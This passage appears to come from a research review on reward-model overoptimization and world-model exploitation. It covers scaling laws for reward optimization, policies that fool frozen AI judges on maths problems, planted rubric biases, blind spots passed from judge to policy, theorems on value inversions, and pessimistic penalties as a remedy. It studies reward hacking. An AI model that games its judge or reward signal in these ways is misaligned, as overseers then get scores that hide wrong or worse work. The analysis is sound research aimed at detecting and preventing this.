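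These curves average over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. Gao and colleagues print the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a remark about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge, though most people would prefer the sponge. The gold model is also a learned model with its own errors, and the experiment measures only how far the proxies depart from it. Gao and colleagues list this as their main limitation, since real labelers can also prefer answers that only appear to be what they wanted. They also note that the proxies may resemble the gold model more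 than they would resemble people.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If a developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move at most K nats from its starting point, they argue, the achievable gain in gold reward grows as

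Θ(√min{log M, K}),

where Θ means "up to constant factors". Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit.

Aouad and colleagues model a chatbot as a policy that selects answers from a large pool. Each answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A comparison shows which of two answers has the higher reward. The initial policy has no information about rewards, so it earns the average. They prove that, under these assumptions, no policy can beat the initial one by more than σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

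If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, keeping the best of N random answers raises the expected score by about σ√(2 log N). This moves the policy by at most log N nats of KL divergence, so a limit of K nats allows about e^K draws and a gain of about σ√(2K). For any policy within that limit, a standard inequality between expectations and KL divergence bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

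The number of comparisons, M, limits how much reward the policy can gain. M comparisons include at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy has no information about any other answer, so those answers earn only the mean reward on average. At best, the policy can pick the best of the 2pM relevant answers, and since rewards are normally distributed, that answer's reward is at most about σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

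The limits are nearly attainable. A developer can choose about √(2M) answers and rank them by comparing every pair, which takes about M comparisons. A policy stays within its budget if it draws up to e^K of the relevant answers at random and returns the highest-ranked one. The upper limit is based on a larger choice of answers, but for large M and K the policy's gain falls short of it by a factor of at most √2. Noisy labels leave the upper limit unchanged but shrink the guaranteed gain by a constant that depends on the noise.

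In practice, then, the policy should move about log(pM) nats. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one adds no gain that the data can support. Nobody knows p for a real chatbot, so the law doesn't give the budget itself, but ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, whatever p is. The returns diminish quickly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only 40%, and going on to 600,000 adds less than 3%.

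To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They raised M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, varied the strength of optimization and recorded the highest average gold reward. They then fitted a + b × f(M) to these peaks for several functions f. With best-of-n sampling and noise-free labels, f(M) = √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variance. For the smallest proxy, f(M) = M explained 57% and f(M) = √M explained 80%.

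Optimizing with a reweighting that approximates KL-penalized reinforcement learning gave almost the same fits. Noisy labels, which reversed about a third of the preferences, lowered the fit to around 95% or 96%. The data do not always distinguish √log M from log M, since the two fitted equally well for the smallest proxy and log M was very slightly ahead with noisy labels. Each fit had only ten points.

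The experiment leaves K largely untested. It doesn't establish that the best budget grows like log M. Its 8,192 answers correspond to about 8 nats, well below the 12.6 nats the advice would give for 300,000 comparisons at p = 1. Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy or use human preferences, and they list both as future work.

The theory also doesn't predict that expected gold reward will fall with further optimization. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the comparisons, and optimizing harder against such an estimate can never lower the expected gold reward, so the gain levels off once K passes log(pM). Real reward models make systematic errors on unfamiliar answers, and their gold curves go down. The theory can therefore suggest where further optimization stops helping, but measurements like those of Gao and colleagues are still needed to show how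 much gold reward is lost beyond that point. It also assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third, whereas developers train reward models in the hope that they generalize.

### Training against a frozen judge

Developers usually do not train an AI judge on preferences for the task, so it may misjudge answers that the policy already gives. Wang tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. He trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against eight small judges of up to 8 billion parameters. Each judge was given a problem and a solution but no reference answer, and the reward was the judge's calibrated probability that the final answer was correct. He used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, and applied no KL penalty.

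This gave twelve cells, each a combination of judge and policy, with two to four runs per cell. The judges accepted a growing share of the policies' answers to held-out problems in all eleven cells where Wang logged this share. But no cell's average accuracy on these problems rose more than 0.04 above its starting value at any evaluation, and in many cells accuracy fell. The table shows the seven judges that graded the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which started with an accuracy of 0.33.

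| Judge | AUC before training | Answers accepted, step 0 → 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Depth of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.83 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.76 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
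| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.98 |

The AUC, the same measure as the AUROC that Tian and colleagues used for bad plans, here measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. The depth of hacking compares the judge's false-positive rate late in training with its rate at the start. It is 0 if the rate has not changed and 1 if the judge now accepts every wrong answer. Over the twelve cells, depth had a Spearman rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC, so judges with a higher AUC tended to be hacked less deeply. The 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14, and Wang warns that even this interval is optimistic because the cells share judges and policies. Within each model family the larger judge was hacked less deeply, but depth varied across families even at similar sizes, with the three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters ending at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

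The accepted wrong answers looked ordinary. In one, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy correctly calculated that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge assigned this answer a 0.82 probability of being correct.

Flat accuracy could also mean that the training recipe was too weak to teach anything, so Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, using only two runs per policy. The larger policy's held-out accuracy rose by 0.054 (interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judge caused that policy's flat accuracy. The smaller policy's accuracy rose by 0.022, with an interval that includes zero. Its failure to improve under the judges may be due as much to the short recipe as to the judges, but the recipe does not explain why its accuracy collapsed under the weaker judges.

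The training logs also gave a misleading impression of learning. Accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose early in eleven of the twelve cells, but in the four of these that Wang checked, most of the rise came from the policy sampling its most likely answers more often, while the accuracy of those answers barely changed. In the cell with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and the 3-billion-parameter judge, accuracy rose by 0.23 in 50 steps on sampled answers and by 0.035, which is within the noise, on the most likely answers. The same thing happened early in training with the answer key as the reward, so it is not a sign of hacking.

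Wang tested whether hacking depends on the judge alone or, as other researchers have proposed, on the gap in ability between policy and judge, but his results did not settle the question. In a comparison he had specified in advance, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy took 26 steps to pass a set level of hacking against a 3-billion-parameter judge, while the 1.5-billion-parameter policy took 90 steps against a 7-billion-parameter judge, even though the gap was smaller in the second case. This counts against the gap explanation, but twelve cells are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and only one judge was smaller than its policy. The study covers one task, one prompt and judges that answered without reasoning first. An AI agent carried out the computations, and Wang checked the results.

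A judge usually has many kinds of false positive, and a policy does not find them all at once. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that the policy first exploits the kind with the highest product of two rates: how often the initial policy produces such answers and how often the judge accepts them. This held in all 12 of their main runs in which exploitation occurred, though they had fine-tuned the initial policy to produce such answers more often.

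### Rubrics with a planted bias

For tasks such as medical advice, developers often give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria, and use its score as the reward. There is no answer key, so a rising score may reflect better advice or answers that better fit the judge's biases. To separate the two, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added a bias to the judge. They model a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and define reward hacking as training that raises the bias term while true quality stays level or falls. By this definition, a policy can hack a judge without the rise and subsequent fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured.

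In one experiment, a policy with 4 billion parameters was trained on a clean rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a particular stylistic feature. The clean score was also recorded separately, to show when it diverged from the total reward. The experiment tested four features on each of two tasks, instruction following and health questions. In six of the eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. The other two showed no reward hacking, perhaps because the policy rarely produced the feature and so seldom received the bonus.

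The onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. It came earlier when the feature tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps, and later when it appeared mostly in poor ones. The order was the same on both tasks. A feature that accompanies good answers gets reinforced along with them, which is a small-scale example of causal Goodhart. Six runs with one small policy are weak evidence for a general rule, but the mechanism suggests that the biases most closely tied to quality may be the hardest to notice in time.

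Reward hacking hurt performance on tests of the trained skill. On a health benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training on the clean score, while the three hacked policies scored between 36.1 and 44.4. On an instruction-following test, all three hacked policies scored below the untrained one. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by another language model, four of the six hacked policies did about as well as the cleanly trained ones or better. Wang and colleagues suspect that this grader shares some of the planted preferences, which would make a second AI judge a poor check on the first.

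### Blind spots that pass from judge to policy

Besides accepting wrong answers, as in the cases so far, a judge can reject right ones, and Yue and Vance found that these errors can spread further. In 814 runs, they trained two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. At their default settings the judges were too lenient to teach the models any caution, so Yue and Vance also ran the judges with a much higher bar for acceptance.

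One such judge was less confident about the capitals of former states than about present-day ones, and its threshold for accepting an answer was so high that it rejected most of them. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic despite giving the answer a 96% probability of being correct. The model correctly answered twelve such questions among the 750 used in training, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model was given new questions about 187 former-state capitals it had previously known. It refused to answer 98% of them, though it still named the capitals of present-day countries. The model still knew most of the answers, since it got 94% of the refused capitals right when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know". They also showed that the judge's verdicts caused the refusals. When they changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers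 and kept the rest of the grader fixed, the share of refusals rose from 5% to 90%.

When a judge rewarded wrong answers, the model mostly memorized each one for its own question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Even a model trained with the answer key was no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model, when the untrained model sampled 32 answers and abstained where they disagreed. The model has no grader on a new question, so it can carry over only what it can recognize from the question or from the form of its own answer.

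This may explain why the hacking by Wang's policies carried over to held-out problems. A policy can imitate the form of a convincing worked solution on any problem, whereas a short factual answer has almost no form to imitate. Yue and Vance found that when a grader rewarded longer answers, answers to new questions became longer in every run. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

Overall accuracy and abstention rate can miss a blind spot that a model inherits from its judge. A model trained with a strict judge can score about the same on both measures as one trained with a grader that rejects answers at random, even though only the first has stopped answering most questions in a category. A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges doubted the same answers. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the two models then refused to give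 85% and 95% of the capitals of former states that they had known. Before training, developers can check for this problem by counting how many known correct answers the judge rejects for each kind of question.

Yue and Vance also tried training without a judge. They drew 32 samples from the model before training, then rewarded it for giving the answer that at least 20 of them agreed on, and for abstaining when there was no such answer. On average, this came within 0.2 points out of 100 of training with the answer key, and the models refused only about one in ten of the former-state capitals they had known. The method did worse in the one case of six where the model was badly overconfident, and setting the agreement threshold properly takes some labelled questions. All these results are for short answers and models that a KL penalty kept close to their starting point. In the one open-ended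 task they tried, which concerned refusals, the judges' rejections did not fall into categories, so the experiment could not show whether blind spots spread there too.

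## Whether the two are the same failure

The argument that model exploitation and reward-model overoptimization are the same failure is that, in both, optimization follows a learned estimate to a place where the estimate is wrong. For example, a planner runs into a wall, or a chatbot learns to sound right without being right.

1. The optimizer chooses among candidates by an estimate of their value.
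2. The estimate has larger errors where its training data are thin.
3. A stronger search reaches more of the regions where data are thin.
4. So the harder the search, the further the estimate and the true value move apart.

Planners and graded policies clearly share the habit of choosing by an estimate, as both CEM and best-of-n sampling do.

Large errors often do come from thin data. Bhamidipaty and colleagues say that exploitation concentrates where the world model has high epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty due to a lack of data, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of the declines they measured to unfamiliar answers. But large errors can have other causes. The world model in the Wall experiment learned its error from plentiful but wrongly labelled recordings, and Wang's judges accepted many wrong answers that the untrained policy already gave. The argument requires only that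 some region has large errors, whatever caused them.

A stronger search does not always reach that region. The planner reached it on Wall after about a dozen iterations, but on PointMaze it still solved every problem it had solved earlier.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the gap between the estimate and the true value can grow while both are still rising. A designer would have no reason to stop the search in that case. The failures in the last two sections were worse because the true value fell.

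### A selection example

Suppose a program draws n candidates, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring one. The candidates could be action sequences scored by a world model or answers scored by a reward model. Each score is the candidate's true value plus a random error that averages zero.

Ninety-nine percent of candidates are ordinary, such as routes along the corridors or familiar kinds of answers. Their true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 1% are odd, such as routes that run into walls or answers in a style no labeler saw. Their true values have mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3.

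The best guess of a candidate's true value is 0.8 × score for an ordinary candidate and −2 + 0.1 × (score + 2) for an odd one. At a score of 5, that is 4 for an ordinary candidate and −1.3 for an odd one, but the program has access only to the score. Odd candidates make up less than 4% of those that score about 3 but 87% of those that score about 5, because ordinary candidates hardly ever score as high as 5.

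The table gives averages for the winning candidate, from numerical integration. The last column shows its true value if every candidate were ordinary.

| Candidates | Score of the winner | True value of the winner | Chance that the winner is odd | True value if all were ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.74 | 1.34 | 1% | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.89 | 2.01 | 6% | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 4.07 | 1.58 | 32% | 2.90 |
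| 10,000 | 5.98 | −0.66 | 89% | 3.45 |

The true value peaks slightly above 2 at around 200 candidates. By 10,000 it is lower than that of a random candidate, although the score has risen throughout. The usual check would not reveal the problem, because the scores rank about 85% of random pairs correctly.

When the errors have the same spread for every candidate, as in regressional Goodhart, the winner's true value never falls as more candidates are drawn, however large the errors are. If every candidate had a true value with mean 0 and an error with standard deviation 3, the winner's true value would still rise, though only to 1.22 at 10,000 candidates. The fall happens because the errors vary more for some candidates than for others. If the odd candidates were as good on average as the ordinary ones, the winner's true value would still drop from about 1.9 to 0.8, but it would stay above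 that of a random pick. Because the errors in the example are normally distributed even among the odd candidates, the winner's true value would eventually recover, but the program would have to draw hundreds of billions of candidates before it got back to zero.

Simulations of best-of-n selection in *Whether or Where?* (2026) are consistent with this. With normal errors of constant size, the true value never fell as n increased. It did fall when the errors were heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors were much more common than in a normal distribution, and it could also fall when the size of the errors varied between candidates. In the case with the largest drop, selection did worse than random choice. In one case where the true value fell, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

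Theorems also support this. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the errors are independent of the true value and have light enough tails, harder selection raises the expected true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that a proxy with power-law errors, which are very heavy-tailed, can become negatively correlated with the goal. Independence also matters. In one case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the size of the error depends on the goal, and optimizing the proxy drives the goal to zero however heavy or light the error's tail is.

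So a single mechanism can produce both failures, whether the candidates are plans or answers. But the example takes the errors as given. World models and reward models make errors in different ways, and a more exact comparison has to include the environment.

### Value inversions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimizing one reward function could make things worse by another. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

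J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

One of the reward functions is the proxy and the other is the true reward. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It gives no reward for the kitchen, but it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that the owner strictly prefers.

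*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the same definition with transition models in place of reward functions. The reward stays fixed, J₁ is the value of a policy under the true dynamics, and J₂ is its value under the learned ones. Two transition models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Under both definitions, such a pair is a value inversion. The maze agent's model is exploitable in this sense because the three-step path has a higher value than the seven-step path under the model but a lower value in the real maze.

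Inversions are very hard to avoid once policies can be random. Suppose the cleaning robot can clean a room with some probability. If it cleans the attic half the time and never cleans another room, it earns 0.5 from both the owner's reward and the proxy that ignores the kitchen. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it earns 1 from the owner's reward and 0 from the proxy. The proxy had no inversions when the robot either always or never cleaned each room, but now it has one.

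Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies alike. Their Theorem 1 applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy and every policy close enough to it. On such a set, any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable relative to each other are equivalent. If neither the proxy nor the true reward is trivial, a proxy that is safe to optimize over the set must therefore rank its policies as the true reward does.

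The argument is short for policies with memory. Take two value functions, J₁ and J₂, that agree on the best policy and on the worst, since any other pair already has an inversion. Consider policies that toss a weighted coin once, at the start, and then follow either the best policy or the worst. As the coin's weight on the best policy goes from 0 to 1, their values run from the lowest to the highest. Any other policy therefore ties with one of these mixtures under J₁ and with one under J₂. If the two mixtures have different weights, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy under one value function and loses to it under the other. To avoid this, the weights must match for every policy, in which case the value functions rank all policies alike.

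This argument also works for transition models, because a policy that tosses a coin once to choose which policy to follow has a value that is a weighted average of those policies' values, whatever the dynamics are. It fails for policies without memory, which must choose again at every step. In a hallway, for example, tossing a coin once and walking in that direction is very different from tossing a coin before each step.

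*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses gradients to handle the harder case. The gradient of a value function is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the value fastest. At any policy, the gradients of J₁ and J₂ can relate in three ways.

- If they point in opposite directions, a small step along one raises one value and lowers the other.
- If they point in different but not opposite directions, some step still does this. Let the gradients be (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which are only 37 degrees apart. The step (−0.5, 1) lowers J₁ by 0.5 and raises J₂ by 0.2.
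- If they point in the same direction, no small step separates them.

Two value functions can lack an inversion on an open set of policies only if their gradients point the same way at every policy in the set. The value of a policy in a finite MDP is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere. If the gradients agree across the open set, they therefore agree across the whole policy space, and the two value functions rank all policies alike. This gives the paper's Theorem 1, that any two non-trivial, non-equivalent value functions have an inversion on any policy set that contains an open set.

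The theorem applies whether the value functions differ in their rewards or in their dynamics. The earlier result on reward hacking is a special case. The theorem also implies that a learned world model is exploitable if it misranks or wrongly ties even one pair of policies, unless it gives all policies the same value. Restricting the agent to policies within a small margin of the best, or to nearly deterministic ones, does not prevent this, because both sets still contain an open set.

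### Where rewards and dynamics part ways

Errors in the reward and errors in the dynamics affect return differently. Return is linear in the reward, so averaging two reward functions always averages their returns, but it is nonlinear in the dynamics. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every step it stays in a room, with γ = 0.9. Its return is 10 if it never slips out and 1 if it always slips out after the first step, for an average of 5.5. Averaging the two dynamics models gives a model in which the agent stays with probability one half at each step, and its return there is 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8.

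Reward functions are also less constrained than transition models, because a designer can negate a reward function but not a set of probabilities. Skalse and colleagues use negation to prove a result about finite sets of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite MDP. For these sets, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually turns the reward function into its negative and stops when a pair of policies that the original ranked differently first ties. The reward function at that point is not equivalent to the original, but it has not reversed the order of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the condition, overlooked in the original proof, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

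Transition models have no such guarantee. The paper's counterexample has two states, two actions and an agent that starts in either state with equal probability. One action earns 1 in the first state and the other earns 1 in the second. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third does so only in the first state. With γ = 0.9, their returns are 10, 0 and a value between 0.5 and 9.5, whatever the dynamics are. Every transition model therefore ranks the three policies alike, so there is no interesting unexploitable pair.

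The counterexample is a weak reason for alarm, because a planner could use any model in it and still choose the best of the three policies. It shows that the existence proof for rewards does not carry over to models, but it is not an example of a finite set in which exploitation is unavoidable. The paper leaves open whether some condition guarantees a safe but imperfect model on finite sets.

The translation between the failures also works in only one direction. Given any exploitable pair of transition models, the paper constructs a proxy reward that is hackable in the true environment. Let π be the policy with the higher return under the true dynamics and π′ the one with the higher return under the model. The proxy reward for each state and action is π′'s discounted visit count minus π's, both under the true dynamics. π′ always has the higher proxy return, because the difference between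 the two policies' proxy returns is a sum of squares.

The reverse construction, which recasts a reward error as an error in the dynamics, can fail. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for action a₁ and another gives 1 for action a₂. They rank the policies "always choose a₁" and "always choose a₂" in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. But neither policy's return under either reward depends on where the actions lead, so no error in the dynamics could reverse the ranking. A chatbot's single answer is an extreme case, because it ends the episode and leaves no dynamics to get wrong.

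### What the translation preserves

The construction from exploitation to hacking shows that the two failures can produce the same wrong ranking, but it leaves open whether they arise in the same way. It uses the model's error only to pick out the two policies. If one maze model lacks a wall and another misplaces a door, but both lead the planner to wrongly prefer the same path, the construction gives the same proxy reward for both. In the real maze, this proxy would reward the agent for pushing at the wall, whereas the planner maximized the correct reward in an incorrect model of the maze.

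An identity proved by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, is a better guide to causes because it includes the error itself. They consider a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Let P and P̂ be the true and learned dynamics, r̂ the learned reward, and V̂ the value that the model predicts for the rest of the episode under the policy π. Rearranged, their identity says that the return the model predicts for π equals the return that π would earn in the real environment if every state and action paid

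r̂ + (P̂ − P)V̂.

The second term is the predicted value of the model's next state minus the predicted value of the true next state. An error in the dynamics therefore acts like an error in the reward at the state and action where the model is wrong.

Suppose the plan in the maze has three moves: up to the wall, through it, and into the goal. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1. After the second move, the model puts the agent beyond the wall, where the remaining move is worth 1. In reality the agent is still in front of the wall, where the remaining move is worth 0 because even going through the wall would not reach the goal. The model therefore predicts the same total reward that the plan would earn in a real maze where pushing at the wall on the second move gives a reward of 1.

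This is the strongest support for treating the two failures as one, but it holds for one policy at a time. If the plan's third move led away from the goal, the remaining move would be worth 0 on both sides of the wall, and the extra reward would disappear. A reward model's error on a given answer is the same whichever policy wrote it, whereas the effect of a world model's error on the predicted return depends on what the agent plans to do next.

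The size of a prediction error is a poor guide to its harm. Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small error in the dynamics can reverse the ranking of two actions. They also prove that a model can be as wrong as possible about the next state and still give every policy its exact value. For instance, a model might always mispredict the colour of an indicator light that affects nothing else.

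The theorems about inversions also don't give their size. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes two examples in a three-state environment where a policy can earn at most 10. For each, it reports the largest margin by which one policy can beat another under the true dynamics while losing by at least as much under the learned dynamics. This margin was 0.66 for one learned model and 4.35 for the other, although the second had the smaller maximum error in its transition probabilities. The same paper proves that a short enough effective horizon keeps every inversion below a chosen size.

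The theorems also do not imply that an optimizer will reach an inversion. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts harmless cases, in which the overlooked policy has a low proxy reward and a high true reward. They point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a way to stop climate change, so it matters little that its reward function would rank doing so below washing dishes.

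*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a narrower definition. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of a reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If random choice is the reference in the selection example, the winner of 10,000 candidates counts as hacking because it earns less true reward than a random choice would on average. The winner of 1,000 does not, even though it is worse than the winner of 100.

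The narrower definition fits planners just as well. On Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, the copied policy is a natural reference, and the hard search failed the test badly. The definition also rules out the trivial failures that make the general theorems so sweeping, but it doesn't specify how the optimizer came to fail.

### The geometry of a falling return

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains that route for a wrong reward function in a known environment. Each policy's occupancy measure, which records how often it visits each state-action pair, is a point in a space with one axis per pair. The points for all policies form a convex region with flat sides, whose corners are deterministic policies. Because return is the sum of each pair's reward times its visit count, a reward function gives a direction in this space, and optimizing it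 means moving as far as possible in that direction within the region.

If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the region raises both. When the path reaches a side of the region, it can continue only along that side. It then follows the permitted direction that raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose the proxy points east and the true reward points 60 degrees south of east. Each unit travelled east raises the proxy return by 1 and the true return by 0.5. If the path then meets a side that runs north-east and follows it, each further unit raises the proxy return by 0.71 and lowers the true return by 0.26. The designer, who sees only the proxy return, notices only that it is rising more slowly.

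Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance can only shrink along such a path, because each side the path meets bends it further from the proxy's direction. This explains why the true return tends to fall late in optimization, and why a proxy close to the true reward is safer, since the path has to bend further before the true return falls.

To see how common such falls are, they generated small environments, including grids, trees and random MDPs, and mixed each true reward with a random one to obtain proxies at various distances from it. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true return rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. This figure is weak evidence of how often trained reward models fail, since the proxies were random mixtures and the optimizer solved each problem almost exactly. But the experiment shows that a misdirected reward and the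 limits of the environment are enough to cause a fall, even without a neural network or sampling noise.

The geometry also gives a stopping rule. If the designer knows that the proxy is at most θ degrees from the true reward, and the proxy has length 1, optimization should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ. With θ at 60 degrees the threshold is 0.87, so the path above stops when it reaches the side. The rule kept the true reward from falling in every experiment, but it stops when any reward within θ degrees of the proxy could fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. This lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the kind of environment.

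A planner with a wrong world model has the right direction but the wrong region, which includes points that no real policy can reach. The agent's real visit counts differ from the predicted ones, as the maze agent's did when it stopped at the wall. The angle between two rewards does not measure how far apart the predicted and real visit counts are, so the stopping rule cannot be used here without changes.

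### Access to the truth

The most important practical difference is how hard it is to find out that the proxy is wrong. When the maze agent executes its plan, it bumps into the wall and can record the transition. This gives it a correct training example at exactly the spot the planner exploited, with no work beyond the step itself. When a chatbot gives an answer, nothing in the conversation reveals the answer's true reward. Somebody has to judge it, and the judge may make the same mistake as the reward model.

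Judgements also carry less information than observations, because a comparison identifies the better of two options, while a transition gives the whole next state. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained world models from comparisons alone, using a program instead of a human labeler to always pick the rollout closer to the true dynamics. They needed around a million comparisons to reach errors comparable to those from a thousand observed transitions. The ratio is rough, because on one of the four puzzles the models trained on comparisons ended up far more accurate.

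People who compare imagined plans can also make matters worse. As Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out, a person who is shown the three-step and seven-step paths and asked which is better at reaching the goal may well choose the three-step path because it is faster. A reward model trained on that choice would reinforce the world model's error. The same person would probably reject the three-step path if asked which one looked physically possible.

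Observation is also limited because a trajectory shows only what followed the actions the agent took. Zhu and colleagues prove that passively watching an agent, for any number of episodes, may not reveal whether a loss came from the world model or from the way the agent used it. They construct environments that produce identical records and differ only in the results of actions the agent never tried. In the two extreme cases, no method using only these records can do better than guessing. Telling them apart requires trying the other actions, some of which may be too dangerous.

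For rewards, Karwowski and colleagues describe a training scheme that improves the proxy as optimization proceeds and provably ends at the best policy. The scheme assumes an oracle that can approximate the true reward with an error that shrinks to zero. Human feedback is the usual substitute, and its error is not guaranteed to shrink this way.

The distinction is between learned dynamics and learned objectives, which does not always match the distinction between robots and chatbots. A robot with a learned planning or constraint cost function has the chatbot's problem, because running the plan shows where the arm went but not whether a person would approve. A chatbot that solves math problems with known answers has something close to the maze agent's advantage, because its answers are easy to check and the check does not depend on how convincing they sound.

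## Pessimistic estimates where data are thin

Pessimism means scoring each option by a low estimate of its value, usually the predicted value minus a penalty that grows with the prediction's uncertainty. A designer can use it even when nobody can check the proxy at the points a search reaches. In the selection example, 1% of the candidates had scores with very large errors, and the winner of 10,000 candidates had an average true value of −0.66, worse than a random pick. Suppose the standard deviation of each candidate's error is also known, and the program subtracts twice that figure from the score. An ordinary candidate then loses 1 point and a high-error one loses 6. High-error candidates win only about 2% of the time, and the winner's average true value rises to about 3.4, close to the 3.45 it would reach if every candidate were ordinary.

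All of this improvement depends on correctly identifying which candidates have large errors. If the program wrongly assigns every error a standard deviation of 0.5, it subtracts 1 point from every score, so the ranking doesn't change and the same candidate wins.

Conservative value learning needs no estimate of uncertainty. The algorithm learns a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the return that follows action a in state s, and training lowers this estimate for behaviour missing from the recorded data. If a world model correctly predicts what lies beyond the recorded corridors of a maze, a pessimistic planner with a good uncertainty estimate can use that prediction freely, whereas a conservative value function still assigns a lower value to entering the unrecorded corridor.

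### Pessimism in a world model

The best-known methods of both kinds for learned dynamics date from 2020 and 2021. They are designed for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent cannot collect new data to correct its model.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a policy inside the learned model on a reduced reward,

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u(s, a) estimates the model's error at that state and action and λ sets the size of the penalty. An error in the dynamics acts like a false reward at the place where the model is wrong, so a large enough deduction at the same place cancels it. In the maze with γ = 0.9, the three-step path through the wall has a predicted return of 0.73 and the real seven-step path has 0.48. If the move through the wall is the second move and carries a penalty of 0.4, discounting reduces the penalty to 0.36. The false path's return drops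 to 0.37, and the planner takes the real one.

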